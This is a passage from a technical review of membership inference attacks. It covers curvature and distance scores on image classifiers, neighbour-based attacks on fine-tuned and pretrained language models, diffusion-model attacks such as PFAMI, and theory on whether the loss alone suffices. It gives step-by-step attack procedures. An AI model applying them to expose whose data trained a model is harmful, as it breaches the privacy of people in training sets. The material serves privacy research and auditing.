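Ravikumar and colleagues also give a theory of when curvature should work better than confidence. Their theory relies on differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. They measure how well a score distinguishes members using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the score's distribution over models trained with the record and its distribution over models trained without it.

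For confidence, the divergence is at most ε. For curvature, Ravikumar and colleagues derive the bound

[L·m·(1 − e^(−ε)) + c]² / (2σ²),

where m is the number of training records, L is the largest possible loss and σ is the standard deviation of the curvature scores. The term c collects allowances for generalisation error, model bias and the smoothness of the Hessian. The bound grows with m, so they conclude that curvature should outperform confidence on a large enough dataset, provided that both bounds are tight.

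That condition can't hold. An attacker computes curvature from the trained model, and no computation on the result of a differentially private procedure can weaken its guarantee. The divergence for curvature is therefore also at most ε, however large the dataset. Once the curvature bound exceeds ε, it is too loose to show which score works better. The proof leaves out the factor of ½ in front of the Hessian in the expansion, and restoring it makes the curvature bound four times as large.

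The experiments on dataset size don't depend on the theorem. On random subsets of CIFAR-100, the log version outperformed the earlier attacks once the training set passed about 5,000 images, and the ratio version did so at about 15,000 to 20,000. The attacks became less successful as the training set grew, although the bound rises with m. Ravikumar and colleagues acknowledge that L and σ also change in practice, so the bound doesn't predict a simple trend.

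They also trained models with different values of ε and found that the attack's AUC followed the predicted shape. But they fitted the curve's constants to the same results, so many formulas that rise and then level off might have matched equally well.

### High curvature and memorisation

Curvature also varies greatly among members, and the highest values tend to belong to images the model has memorised. Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score, proposed in 2019, is the change in a model's prediction on a record when the record is left out of training. If 95% of models trained on a mislabelled image reproduce its wrong label, and 5% of models trained without it do, its score is 0.90. In 2020, Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of models to estimate these scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

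*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) approximated Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores from a single training run. It used the trace of the squared Hessian, which ignores whether the loss surface bends up or down, and averaged it over all training epochs. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Among the most memorised images, it was 0.90 and 0.87.

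Cosine similarity makes the match look closer than it is, because neither measure can be very negative. Two unrelated sets of scores that both follow an exponential distribution would have a similarity of 0.5. Garg and colleagues accept that the similarity describes the dataset as a whole, not individual images.

In a more direct test, they changed 1% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random, trained a network, and ranked the images by curvature. An image with a changed label ranked above one with an unchanged label 97% of the time. Ranking by curvature also uncovered mistakes already in ImageNet, where 45 of the 100 training images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels.

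In *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024) proved an upper bound on memorisation that depends on curvature and ε. High curvature therefore allows memorisation but does not guarantee it.

These results are consistent with the lower average curvature of members. A member with a wrong label has high curvature compared with other members, whereas membership inference depends on whether the same image would have had a different curvature if the model had never seen it. An attacker who applied one curvature threshold to all images would therefore miss many of the most memorised members.

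### How training flattens the surface

A two-class linear classifier shows why curvature changes during training. With weights w and confidence p, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input has trace p(1 − p)‖w‖₂². For a given w, the trace is largest when p is 1/2 and almost zero when p is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose a member and a non-member both have a confidence of 0.8 and a curvature of 16 early in training, when the weights have a norm of 10. Further training doubles the norm and raises the member's confidence to 0.999, but leaves the non-member's at 0.8. The member's curvature falls to 0.4, while the non-member's rises to 64.

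Garg and colleagues measured the same pattern in a ResNet on CIFAR-100. Average curvature on the training images rose until about the 20th pass through the data, when the network began to overfit, and then fell. On validation images, which the network had not trained on, it rose throughout. Garg and colleagues explain that training keeps raising the margins of training images that the network already classifies correctly, until small changes to those images hardly affect the output, but does not do this for validation images.

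They averaged curvature over the whole training run because, by the end, the loss surface may be flat even around an image that was very hard for the network to learn.

Network size also affects the gradient and curvature of the loss around training images. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, trained convolutional networks of many sizes for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, after changing 20% of the labels. They measured both quantities at the training images and along paths of slightly altered copies. Both peaked near the interpolation threshold, the size of the smallest network that fits every training label, and fell quickly in larger networks.

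The largest networks were nearly flat around their training images. They gave confident predictions throughout the neighbourhood of each image, even when its label was wrong. This contradicts the common picture that a large model fits each odd record with a narrow spike and behaves normally everywhere else. Longer training had the same effect as greater size: sharpness rose and then fell. The pattern also held for ResNets with ordinary data augmentation, although the surface became much sharper around the most heavily altered copies.

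### Peaks or plateaus

A peak in the model's confidence is a dip in its loss. Jalalzai and colleagues conjectured that members sit on steep peaks and non-members on flatter ground, but the experiments on curvature and network size suggest that many members sit on plateaus. Four simple curves show how far these accounts are compatible. Each curve gives the loss after moving by t along one line in a two-class model. The decision boundary is therefore where the loss reaches 0.69, and the curvature is the second derivative.

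| Record | Loss after moving t | Curvature | Distance to boundary | Small movements that raise the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member on a slope | 0.2 + t + 20t² | 40 | 0.13 | About half |
| Member in a narrow dip | 0.01 + 100t² | 200 | 0.08 | All |
| Member in a wide bowl | 0.01 + 5t² | 10 | 0.37 | All |
| Member on a plateau | 0.01 up to a distance of 0.3, then rising by 20 per unit | 0 | 0.33 | None |

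All three members have the same loss, so the loss attack would classify them the same way. Merlin would find the members in the dip and the bowl but miss the one on the plateau. Rules that infer membership from low curvature or from distance to the boundary would find the members in the bowl and on the plateau but miss the one in the dip.

Most of the findings fit a picture in which some members lie in wide bowls of the loss surface and others on plateaus. In a wide bowl, the loss rises in every direction but the curvature is lower than around the non-member, so Merlin's results and those of *Curvature Clues* can both be right. The members whose loss did not change in Merlin's test would be on plateaus. Both shapes also fit the premise of label-only attacks, which *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) describes as members being more robust to noise and adversarial changes.

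These findings conflict with the idea that members typically sit in narrow dips. The member in the dip has five times the non-member's curvature and is closer to the boundary. If most members looked like this, training images would have higher average curvature than test images, and distance attacks would be wrong to treat points farther from the boundary as members. Jalalzai and colleagues' version requires a member to be more sensitive to small movements than a non-member and to lie farther from the boundary, and none of the three members meets both conditions.

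Sharma and colleagues found that masking important pixels changed the predictions more for members than for non-members. This result fits peaks, but it could also fit plateaus, because even the smallest change replaced 10% of the pixels. On the curves, a movement of 0.1 leaves the plateau member's confidence at 0.99 and lowers the non-member's from 0.82 to 0.61. After a movement of 0.4, the plateau member has lost 0.86 and the non-member 0.80. The member loses less after the small movement and more after the large one because it starts higher and its plateau ends in a steep drop.

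The masking result is therefore compatible with low curvature at the record itself. Testing whether the plateau exists would require measuring the same networks and images over a range of distances.

Part of the difference in curvature may come from images that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, which are more common among non-members. In 2020, Rezaei and Liu examined input gradients and distances separately for correctly classified and misclassified images, and found that networks mostly responded alike to training and test images within each group. Ravikumar and colleagues don't report curvature for correctly classified images alone. Curvature also partly measures confidence, as the formula p(1 − p)‖w‖₂² shows, so it's unclear whether it adds any information beyond the loss.

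The typical shape probably depends on training length and the network's spare capacity. Early in training, many members have not reached a minimum, so Merlin has little to detect. Near the point where the network only just fits its data, members are more likely to sit in sharp dips, especially if they are mislabelled. With more training or a larger network, the dips widen and flatten. Curvature then separates members from non-members more clearly, but Merlin may miss members around which the loss no longer changes at all.

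Adding data to a network of fixed size should have the opposite effect, because it uses up spare capacity and moves the network back towards the interpolation threshold. This is an extrapolation, since Gamba and colleagues varied the size of the network, not the dataset. The kind of data also matters. When Ravikumar and colleagues trained on only the lowest-curvature images of CIFAR-100, their attack became more successful as the subset grew. It also did better than on random subsets of similar size, so choosing easy, typical images for training did not protect them.

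## The same idea in language models and image generators

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token. For example, no sentence is a tenth of the way from "The patient has asthma" to "The patient has diabetes". A pixel value, by contrast, can change by a thousandth.

A language model also has no single decision boundary. It gives a probability for every possible next token, so a text of 100 tokens involves about 100 predictions, none of which classifies the text as a whole. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) adds that language models are usually much larger than image classifiers, which makes it harder to craft adversarial examples and measure a distance.

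The attacker can still use the loss. For a text, this is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The attacker can compare a text's loss with the losses of similar texts, much as Merlin compares a record with noisy copies, but it is hard to decide what counts as a similar text.

### Swapping a word

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, swap words for close substitutes. For a text x with altered copies x̃₁ to x̃ₙ, called neighbours, the score is

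L(x) − (1/n) Σ L(x̃ᵢ).

The attacker calls the text a member if the score is below a threshold γ. A good substitute should leave a sentence about as likely as before, so if the original has a much lower loss than its neighbours, the model may have trained on it. The attack needs score-based access but no reference model.

Mattern and colleagues generate the neighbours with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. When BERT proposes replacements for a word, they randomly erase 70% of the numbers that represent that word instead of hiding it completely. If the word were hidden, BERT would not have its meaning and might complete "The movie was" with "bad" where the original had "great". They keep the 100 most suitable copies of the text, each with one word changed.

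Suppose an attacker tests two ten-token sentences, with four neighbours each. The losses are invented.

| Sentence | Loss | Losses of the neighbours | Average of the neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual, member | 2.10 | 2.50, 2.40, 2.70, 2.60 | 2.55 | −0.45 |
| Cliché, non-member | 1.60 | 1.65, 1.55, 1.70, 1.66 | 1.64 | −0.04 |

The loss attack would pick the cliché, while the neighbourhood comparison with γ = −0.3 picks only the member. The signal shrinks in longer texts because the loss is averaged over tokens. A score of −0.45 over ten tokens means that a swap adds 4.5 to the total loss, and over 100 tokens the same increase would give a score of only −0.045.

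Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, and then tested the attack on it. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They used 60,000 news summaries, 150,000 tweets or 100,000 Wikipedia excerpts as members, and equally many non-members. Each cell gives the AUC and the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
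|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.64, 3.5% | 0.60, 2.1% | 0.52, 1.1% |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 0.79, 8.3% | 0.77, 7.4% | 0.62, 2.3% |
| Reference model: GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 0.76, 4.2% | 0.75, 5.7% | 0.54, 1.2% |
| Reference model trained on data from the same source | 0.94, 18.9% | 0.89, 13.9% | 0.90, 11.7% |

The neighbours helped most where the attacker had no good reference data. But if one in ten news summaries were a member, only about 48% of those the attack flagged would be members. Using five neighbours instead of 100 cut the share of members found on news from 8.3% to 3.0%, and changing two words per neighbour instead of one cut it to 4.1%.

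### Probabilistic variation

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, gave this comparison a basis in curvature. They expect memorisation to leave a local peak in the probability p that the model assigns to text, and they measure the peak with pairs of neighbours on opposite sides of the text. Their probabilistic variation is

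(1/2N) Σ [p(x̃ₙ⁺) + p(x̃ₙ⁻)] − p(x),

where the sum runs over N pairs. The slope cancels within each pair, which leaves an estimate of the average second derivative. To make a pair, the attacker hides 20% of the tokens and lets another model fill them in. For each substitute, the attacker then looks for a token that differs from the original in roughly the opposite way.

The attack, SPV-MIA, also corrects for texts that are easy for any model.

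1. The attacker prompts the target model with short pieces of public text and saves what it generates.
2. The attacker fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the generated text. This copy is the reference model.
3. The attacker computes the probabilistic variation of the candidate text on both models and subtracts one from the other.

The variation is negative at a peak, but the published rule classifies a text as a member when the difference is high. The attack could not have succeeded as it did with that sign, so the code presumably reverses it.

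Fu and colleagues fine-tuned four language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on three datasets for ten passes each. SPV-MIA reached an average AUC of 0.92 and found 47% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. On average, the neighbourhood comparison reached an AUC of 0.60 and found 3% of members at the same false positive rate.

Most of that gain came from the reference model. On two of the language models, Fu and colleagues removed each part of the attack in turn, with these average AUCs over the three datasets:

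| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic variation without the reference model | 0.65 |
| Reference model without the variation | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.92 |

Fu and colleagues suggest dropping the variation when the attacker wants to make fewer queries.

### Noise inside the model

Inside a language model, text does have small movements. The first layer, the embedding layer, turns each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker who can reach that layer can add noise to them. Galli, Melis and Cucinotta (2024), in *Noisy Neighbors*, write the model as g(e(x)), where e is the embedding layer and g is the rest, and compute the output for a neighbour as

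g(e(x) + ρ), with ρ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The noise moves a text embedding of n numbers by a distance of about σ√n. The score is again the loss of the original minus the average loss of its neighbours.

Galli and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on 60% of a collection of Wikipedia articles. With ten noisy neighbours per text, the AUC was 0.727, compared with 0.753 for an attack with ten shadow models. That comparison may favour the noise method, because they trained the shadow models on tenths of the same 60%, so each member was also in one shadow model's training data. The AUC also peaked sharply at one value of σ, and finding that value requires texts of known membership. They present the method as a tool that takes little compute for auditors, who have such texts and access to the embedding layer, rather than as a realistic attack.

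Fu and colleagues also tried SPV-MIA with noise in the embeddings, adding each random vector once and subtracting it once. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average AUC was 0.944 with noise, 0.930 with paired word substitutions and 0.918 with ordinary neighbours. The choice of neighbours makes little difference once the attacker has a reference model.

### Image generators

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. During training, it learns to remove noise added to real images. It doesn't predict a class, so it has no decision boundary. Computing the exact probability of an image is impractical, but the model's error in removing noise from the image gives a rough guide to that probability.

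*A Probabilistic Fluctuation based Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack called PFAMI. The paper's first author, Wenjie Fu, also led the SPV-MIA paper.

1. The attacker adds noise to the image at ten levels and averages the model's errors. Call this average E(x). The estimated probability is −E(x), on a relative scale.
2. The attacker does the same for M altered copies of the image, usually crops.
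3. The score is the average relative rise in error, (1/M) Σ [E(x̃ⱼ) − E(x)] / E(x).
4. The attacker calls the image a member if the score reaches a threshold.

If the error is 0.020 on an image and 0.026 on its crop, the score is 0.30. If the errors are 0.022 and 0.0225, the score is 0.02. The paper describes members' scores as positive, but its published formula divides by the negative estimate −E(x), which would make them negative. The version above matches the description.

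The attacker also trains a reference model to correct for difficulty. With one crop (20 queries per image), PFAMI had an AUC of 0.965 on a diffusion model trained on 50,000 photographs of faces and 0.961 on one trained on 30,000 images of objects, compared with 0.867 and 0.859 for the best earlier attack. A second version, using ten crops and a small neural network to analyse the pattern of errors, reached 0.986 on the faces. Without the crops, its AUC fell to 0.781, so the neighbours contributed far more here than in SPV-MIA.

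In the second version, the crops shrink by a factor that runs from 0.98 down to 0.7. These are not small movements, so the link to a second derivative is loose. PFAMI also did well on Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, after fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures, finding 77% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

These results come from models that trained many times on small collections, but *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) found that attacks fail under more realistic conditions. Newer attacks do better on the research datasets. In *DIME*, Do and Alabi (2026) split the error of an ideal denoiser into a term for how accurately it reconstructs the image and a term for how densely packed the nearby training examples are. Their attack needs as few as two queries and finds up to three times as many members as earlier attacks at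 a false positive rate of 1%.

### Fine-tuning data and pretraining data

The same division appears in research on language models. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses enormous collections of text and goes through most of it about once. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times, so each text leaves a stronger trace in the model.

Attacks on fine-tuned models have kept improving, though not by using better neighbours. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the tokens the fine-tuned model fails to predict. It divides the total increase in log-probability that fine-tuning caused at those tokens by the total decrease. On a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the attack found 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, with two queries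 per text instead of the 101 that the neighbourhood comparison needs.

Ilić and colleagues also ran the published SPV-MIA code on that model, and it found 17.5% of members. Fu and colleagues had reported 67.3% on Wikipedia text, but they used a larger GPT-2 and fine-tuned it for ten passes instead of three.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the fine-tuned and pretrained models on short runs of consecutive tokens and counts how often the comparison suggests membership. Across eleven datasets, this attack had an average AUC of 0.839 and identified 14.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The best earlier attack had an average AUC of 0.754 and identified 5.2%.

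Fine-tuning sometimes leaks less than this. Ilić and colleagues' attack found 82.6% of members when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles by updating all its weights, but 1.5% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

Pretraining data are much harder to detect. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on a large public text collection called the Pile. On the Pile as a whole, the neighbourhood comparison had AUCs between 0.499 and 0.511. The best attack, which uses a reference model, reached at most 0.558.

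Duan and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the models were trained on a huge dataset with only about one pass through it. In a separate set of models, the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes. The second explanation is that non-members overlap with the training data. In the average non-member from a collection of medical papers, 41% of the seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the Pile.

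They also replaced one random token in each of a set of members. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members, the loss attack flagged none of the edited members. A text with one wrong word reveals almost everything the original does, so a test for the exact text may miss the leak that matters to the person concerned.

Pretraining may leave a trace even when attacks perform near chance. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that LiRA with 128 reference models can succeed on pretrained language models, though its success is limited.

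*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that need less compute on OLMo 2, a family of models whose entire training data is public. It matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The neighbourhood comparison had an average AUC of 0.55 on pretraining data, 0.68 on data from mid-training (a later stage that uses selected high-quality text) and 0.55 on post-training data, which teaches the model to follow instructions. The best of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples adjusts the loss for how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, and it averaged 0.68 across the stages.

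The higher mid-training figure comes mostly from mathematics exercises. The eight most effective attacks averaged an AUC of 0.86 on three sets of purpose-written maths problems and 0.59 on everything else, including maths discussions from the web. Repetition does not explain the difference, since some web pages appeared nine times in the training data, while one of the easily detected maths sets appeared only 1.5 times on average.

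### When the score detects the source

Some tests have made attacks on pretraining data look much stronger by taking members and non-members from different periods. One well-known benchmark uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. A model trained in 2020 will have a high loss on an article about a later event, whether or not training left traces of individual articles. The padding in the 2022 adversarial-distance experiments caused a similar problem.

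Duan and colleagues measured the effect by replacing their Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. On the largest model, the AUC rose from 0.520 to 0.626 for the neighbourhood comparison and from 0.579 to 0.796 for the reference-model attack. The model and the source of the members were the same, so the date of the articles presumably explains most of the increase.

A simple check is to guess membership without using the model. A 2024 survey of attacks on language models, also titled *SoK* but separate from the survey of explanation attacks, did this with a classifier based only on which words a text contains, and found strong differences between members and non-members in all six datasets it examined. Shi and colleagues ran the same check on their matched data, and the classifier's AUC was within 0.02 of random guessing for every type of text.

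They then built a second version of the benchmark without the matching. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the plain loss attack rose by 0.29, while that of the compression-adjusted attack fell by 0.31. The AUC of the neighbourhood comparison changed significantly on six of seven types of text, but never by more than 0.12. This method compares each text with copies that share its subject, style and date, which probably cancels part of the difference between sources.

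Even the matched benchmark may be slightly too easy. Shi and colleagues discarded non-members if 20% or more of their 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. Duan and colleagues had applied a similar filter to their own non-members, with seven-word sequences, and the AUC of the neighbourhood comparison on Wikipedia rose from 0.520 to 0.612. They warned that such a filter selects the non-members least like the training data. The AUC of 0.55 on OLMo 2's pretraining data may therefore overstate how well the attack would work against ordinary non-members.

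## Whether the surroundings reveal more than the loss at the point

Measuring a distance, a curvature or the losses of neighbouring texts takes extra queries, gradients or models. This helps only if the model's behaviour around a record contains information about membership that the loss at the record lacks. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) argued in *White-box vs Black-box* that it contains none. They reasoned that the best possible attack compares the loss with a threshold specific to the record, and that access to all the model's parameters would not improve on it.

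### Why the loss might be enough

The argument has four steps.

1. Training involves chance, such as the order in which the model processes the records, so the same data can produce different parameters. Each training set therefore gives a probability distribution over parameters.
2. Suppose the attacker knows all the other training records. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a candidate record is a member equal the prior odds multiplied by a ratio. The top of the ratio is the probability density of the target's parameters if the training data included the record, and the bottom is the density if they did not.
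3. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that this density is proportional to exp(−total training loss/T). The temperature T sets how random training is. With a small T, training almost always ends at parameters with a very low loss.
4. Including the record adds its loss ℓ to the total. This multiplies the density by exp(−ℓ/T) and changes the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Everything else about the target's parameters cancels out of the ratio.

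If λ is the prior probability of membership, the result is

log-odds of membership = (τ − ℓ)/T + log(λ/(1 − λ)).

The difficulty threshold τ is −T times the logarithm of the average of exp(−ℓ/T) over models trained without the record.

Suppose T is 0.5, the loss is 0.3 and the prior odds are even, so the last term is zero. For a hard record with a τ of 0.8, the log-odds are (0.8 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1, which is a 73% probability of membership. For an easy record with a τ of 0.2, the log-odds are −0.2 and the probability is 45%, so the same loss is weak evidence against membership.

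The threshold τ is a kind of average that gives more weight to low losses. If half of the models trained without a record have a loss of 0.5 on it and the other half have a loss of 1.6, τ is 0.79, lower than the ordinary mean of 1.05. In a toy problem where the model estimates the mean of points drawn from a bell curve, τ is almost exactly half the squared distance between the point and the true mean, so a point's difficulty is how untypical it is.

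Once the attacker knows ℓ, τ, T and λ, no other fact about the model changes the answer, including the distance to the boundary and the curvature. Such facts can help only if the assumed distribution is wrong or the attacker doesn't know τ.

The argument also has a small gap. An attacker who doesn't know the other training records has to average over what they could be, and the parameters may make some possibilities more likely than others. Sablayrolles and colleagues describe their conclusion as asymptotic. In a large dataset, τ should hardly depend on which other records are present, unless one of them nearly duplicates the candidate.

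### Training by stochastic gradient descent

The most doubtful step is assuming this distribution. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, point out that the distribution suits a special training method that adds Gaussian noise at every step and shrinks the steps towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of records, keeps the steps well above zero and stops after a limited number of them.

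Suri and colleagues derived the best membership score under the assumption that the parameters fluctuate around a minimum of the training loss. The score depends on the record's loss and on its influence, H⁻¹∇ℓ, which approximates how the parameters would move if the record had more weight in training. Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the record's loss and H is the second-derivative matrix of the training loss, both taken with respect to the parameters. One term in the score measures the size of the influence, and another measures how well it lines up with the influence of the other training records. An attacker needs the parameters to compute either term.

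This derivation also has doubtful assumptions. One is that each record's loss is close to the average training loss, which is hard to reconcile with large differences in difficulty between records.

Suri and colleagues turned the formula into the inverse Hessian attack and compared it with LiRA, which used 127 reference models. Each cell gives the AUC and the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

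| Data | Loss attack | LiRA | Inverse Hessian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 0.531, 0.0% | 0.644, 1.0% | 0.703, 7.5% |
| MNIST, odd or even digit | 0.500, 0.1% | 0.568, 0.6% | 0.542, 0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 0.507, 0.1% | 0.578, 0.6% | 0.594, 0.9% |

The inverse Hessian attack assumes that the attacker knows every other training record, and its performance drops severely without that knowledge. To check whether this knowledge explained the gain, Suri and colleagues tested an attack that has the same knowledge but uses only the loss. For each of 1,000 records, they trained 100 reference models on all the training data except that record. On a smaller version of Purchase-100, the loss-only attack had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the inverse Hessian attack.

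That is close to a direct test of the 2019 argument, because the loss-only attacker had almost everything the argument requires. It isn't conclusive, because ordinary LiRA reached 0.767 with less knowledge, so this was evidently not the best loss-only attack. The networks were also tiny. The one for Purchase-100 has about 22,500 parameters, and its matrix H already has about 500 million entries.

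Even if the parameters add information, the input's surroundings may not. In a two-class linear classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input always lies along the weight vector, so the loss varies in the same way around any two records with the same label and confidence. The gradient with respect to the weights lies along the record, so two such records can have very different influences. Suri and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to examine the parameters, but not by itself a reason to measure distance or input curvature.

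### Calibrating for difficulty

The unknown threshold τ is a better reason to examine the model's behaviour near the record. LiRA and RMIA use reference models to estimate how difficult a record is. Carlini and colleagues derived LiRA from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that the best test at a given false positive rate compares the probability of the whole model with and without the record in its training data. They could not compute those probabilities, so they used the probabilities of the loss at the record instead. Under the 2019 assumption, this substitution loses no information.

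At first, calibrating the loss threshold for each image seemed to help little. In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues attacked a small CIFAR-10 network with one loss threshold for all images and were right 77.1% of the time. Separate thresholds for each image, estimated from 30 reference models, raised this only to 77.6%. The estimated thresholds were all close to one central value, and the varied training images made them hard to estimate.

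Du and colleagues compared three attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet in 2025, and the benefit of using reference models was clearer in the share of members found at a low false positive rate than in accuracy. The plain loss attack had a balanced accuracy of 60.0% and found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Subtracting the reference models' loss from the target's gave a lower accuracy, 57.4%, but found 0.8% of members at the same false positive rate. LiRA had an accuracy of 61.0% and found 2.6%. Subtraction corrects only for a record's average difficulty, while LiRA also accounts for how much the record's loss varies between models. A loss 0.5 below the average is strong evidence of membership if reference models usually differ by 0.1, and almost none if they differ by 1.

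Correcting the loss with neighbours takes less computation. If training on a record lowers the loss on that record but not on altered copies of it, the average loss of the copies approximates the loss the record would have had as a non-member. The neighbourhood comparison attack for text uses this average as its threshold, and Xu's relative distance makes the same correction using distances instead of losses.

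In the earlier example, suppose the record's loss is 0.3, its true threshold is 0.8 and its neighbours' average loss is also 0.8. The attacker correctly estimates a 73% probability of membership. If training also lowered the neighbours' loss to 0.4, the estimate falls to 55%. On a plateau, where the neighbours' loss is also 0.3, it falls to 50% and the attacker learns nothing. A wide plateau therefore helps an attack that measures distance but hinders one that uses neighbours to judge difficulty.

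Neighbours can also make a non-member look like a member, because a noisy image or an awkward sentence may be harder for any model to predict than the original. A non-member with a loss of 0.3 and neighbours at 0.8 would get the same 73% as the member.

Results on language models suggest that comparing a text with its neighbours is a poor substitute for using a reference model when one is available. In Fu and colleagues' 2023 tests, a reference model alone identified training data far better than probabilistic variation alone, and combining the two was only slightly better than using the reference model alone.

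For image classifiers, it is harder to measure how much the local signals overlap with confidence. Distance to the decision boundary and curvature need not follow confidence in a deep network as they do in a linear classifier. Most tests, however, compare them with an uncalibrated loss or don't compare them with the loss at all. The calibrated curvature attack of 2024 sometimes beat LiRA, but it also needed shadow models. Testing whether the local signal adds anything would require comparing an attack that uses both the calibrated local score and calibrated confidence with one that uses calibrated confidence alone.

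### AMIA: searching for the most revealing neighbour

An attacker with reference models can also choose which neighbour to query. *Membership Inference Attacks on DNNs using Adversarial Perturbations* (Ali, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) presents an adversarial membership inference attack, AMIA, in which the attacker looks for a nearby input on which training with the record makes the largest difference, whether or not the model misclassifies that input.

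1. The attacker splits the candidate records at random into two halves and trains two models on similar data, adding one half to each model's training set. After 50 rounds, each candidate has 50 models trained with it and 50 trained without it.
2. For each candidate, the attacker uses gradients to find a perturbation of at most 0.02 per pixel. It should make the models trained with the candidate as confident as possible in the correct class compared with the others.
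3. The attacker submits the perturbed image to the target and calculates LiRA's likelihood ratio there instead of at the original image.

Ali and colleagues tested this on three datasets, mainly because earlier attacks had done badly on the two simpler ones, where networks overfit less. Their baselines were offline LiRA and EMIA, an attack that trains its reference models on the target's outputs. The combined attack trains AMIA's models on those outputs too. The table gives the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1%.

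| Data | Offline LiRA | EMIA | AMIA | AMIA and EMIA combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2% | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% | 6% | 8% |

On CIFAR-10, where the network classified 96.7% of training images correctly but only 64.6% of test images, offline LiRA did slightly better than AMIA at the same rate.

Each test also used only 200 images, about half of them members, so a false positive rate of 1% means about one non-member was wrongly classified as a member. AMIA's lead over LiRA on MNIST is about four images. Averaged over all thresholds, AMIA's true positive rate on Fashion-MNIST was 0.49, about the same as guessing.

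The comparison also leaves out the most relevant baseline, the full version of LiRA. Both rival attacks used only models trained without the candidates, while AMIA also used models trained with them. Ali and colleagues omitted full LiRA because they estimated that it would take 10,000 models, but that figure assumes separate models for each candidate, and Du and colleagues explain that LiRA can share models between candidates. The 100 models trained for AMIA would have been enough to run full LiRA on the original images without training any more. Without that test, AMIA's gain could come from the perturbation or from its use of models trained on the candidates.

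Du and colleagues' results suggest that the second explanation accounts for much of it. On a ResNet trained on Fashion-MNIST, LiRA identified 1.0% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% when it used models trained in advance, and 6.0% when it used models whose training data included the candidates.

Ali and colleagues also tried random neighbours, adding Gaussian noise to each image several times, calculating a separate likelihood ratio for each noisy copy and averaging the ratios. Carlini and colleagues had found no benefit from pooling the losses of noisy copies. With separate ratios, the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1%, averaged across four attacks, rose by 2.5 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.25 points on MNIST. With about 100 members, the larger gain is two or three images. Both the noise and the adversarial perturbation worked best at a size of 0.02,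 and a larger perturbation quickly made AMIA worse.

### Local queries against LiRA, RMIA and imitative models

Du and colleagues provide the clearest direct test of adversarial queries. Their comparison includes Canary, an attack that adds adversarially optimised queries to LiRA. The table gives the share of members found on ResNets at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the first three columns of results, the attacker trains models after receiving the candidates and can train some of them on the candidates.

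| Attack | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, models trained in advance | Hours on CIFAR-10, models trained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 6.0% | 2.6% | 18.0% | 2.7% | 142 |
| Canary | 6.2% | 2.6% | 18.3% | 2.7% | 183 |
| RMIA | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 80 |
| Imitative attack | 7.1% | 3.6% | 19.8% | 7.3% | 7 |

Optimising the queries gained at most 0.3 percentage points. Canary's models took less time to train than LiRA's (8.6 hours against 14.3 on MNIST), so its queries may have made up for having fewer models. But optimising those queries took another 14 hours, while LiRA scored the candidates in less than ten minutes.

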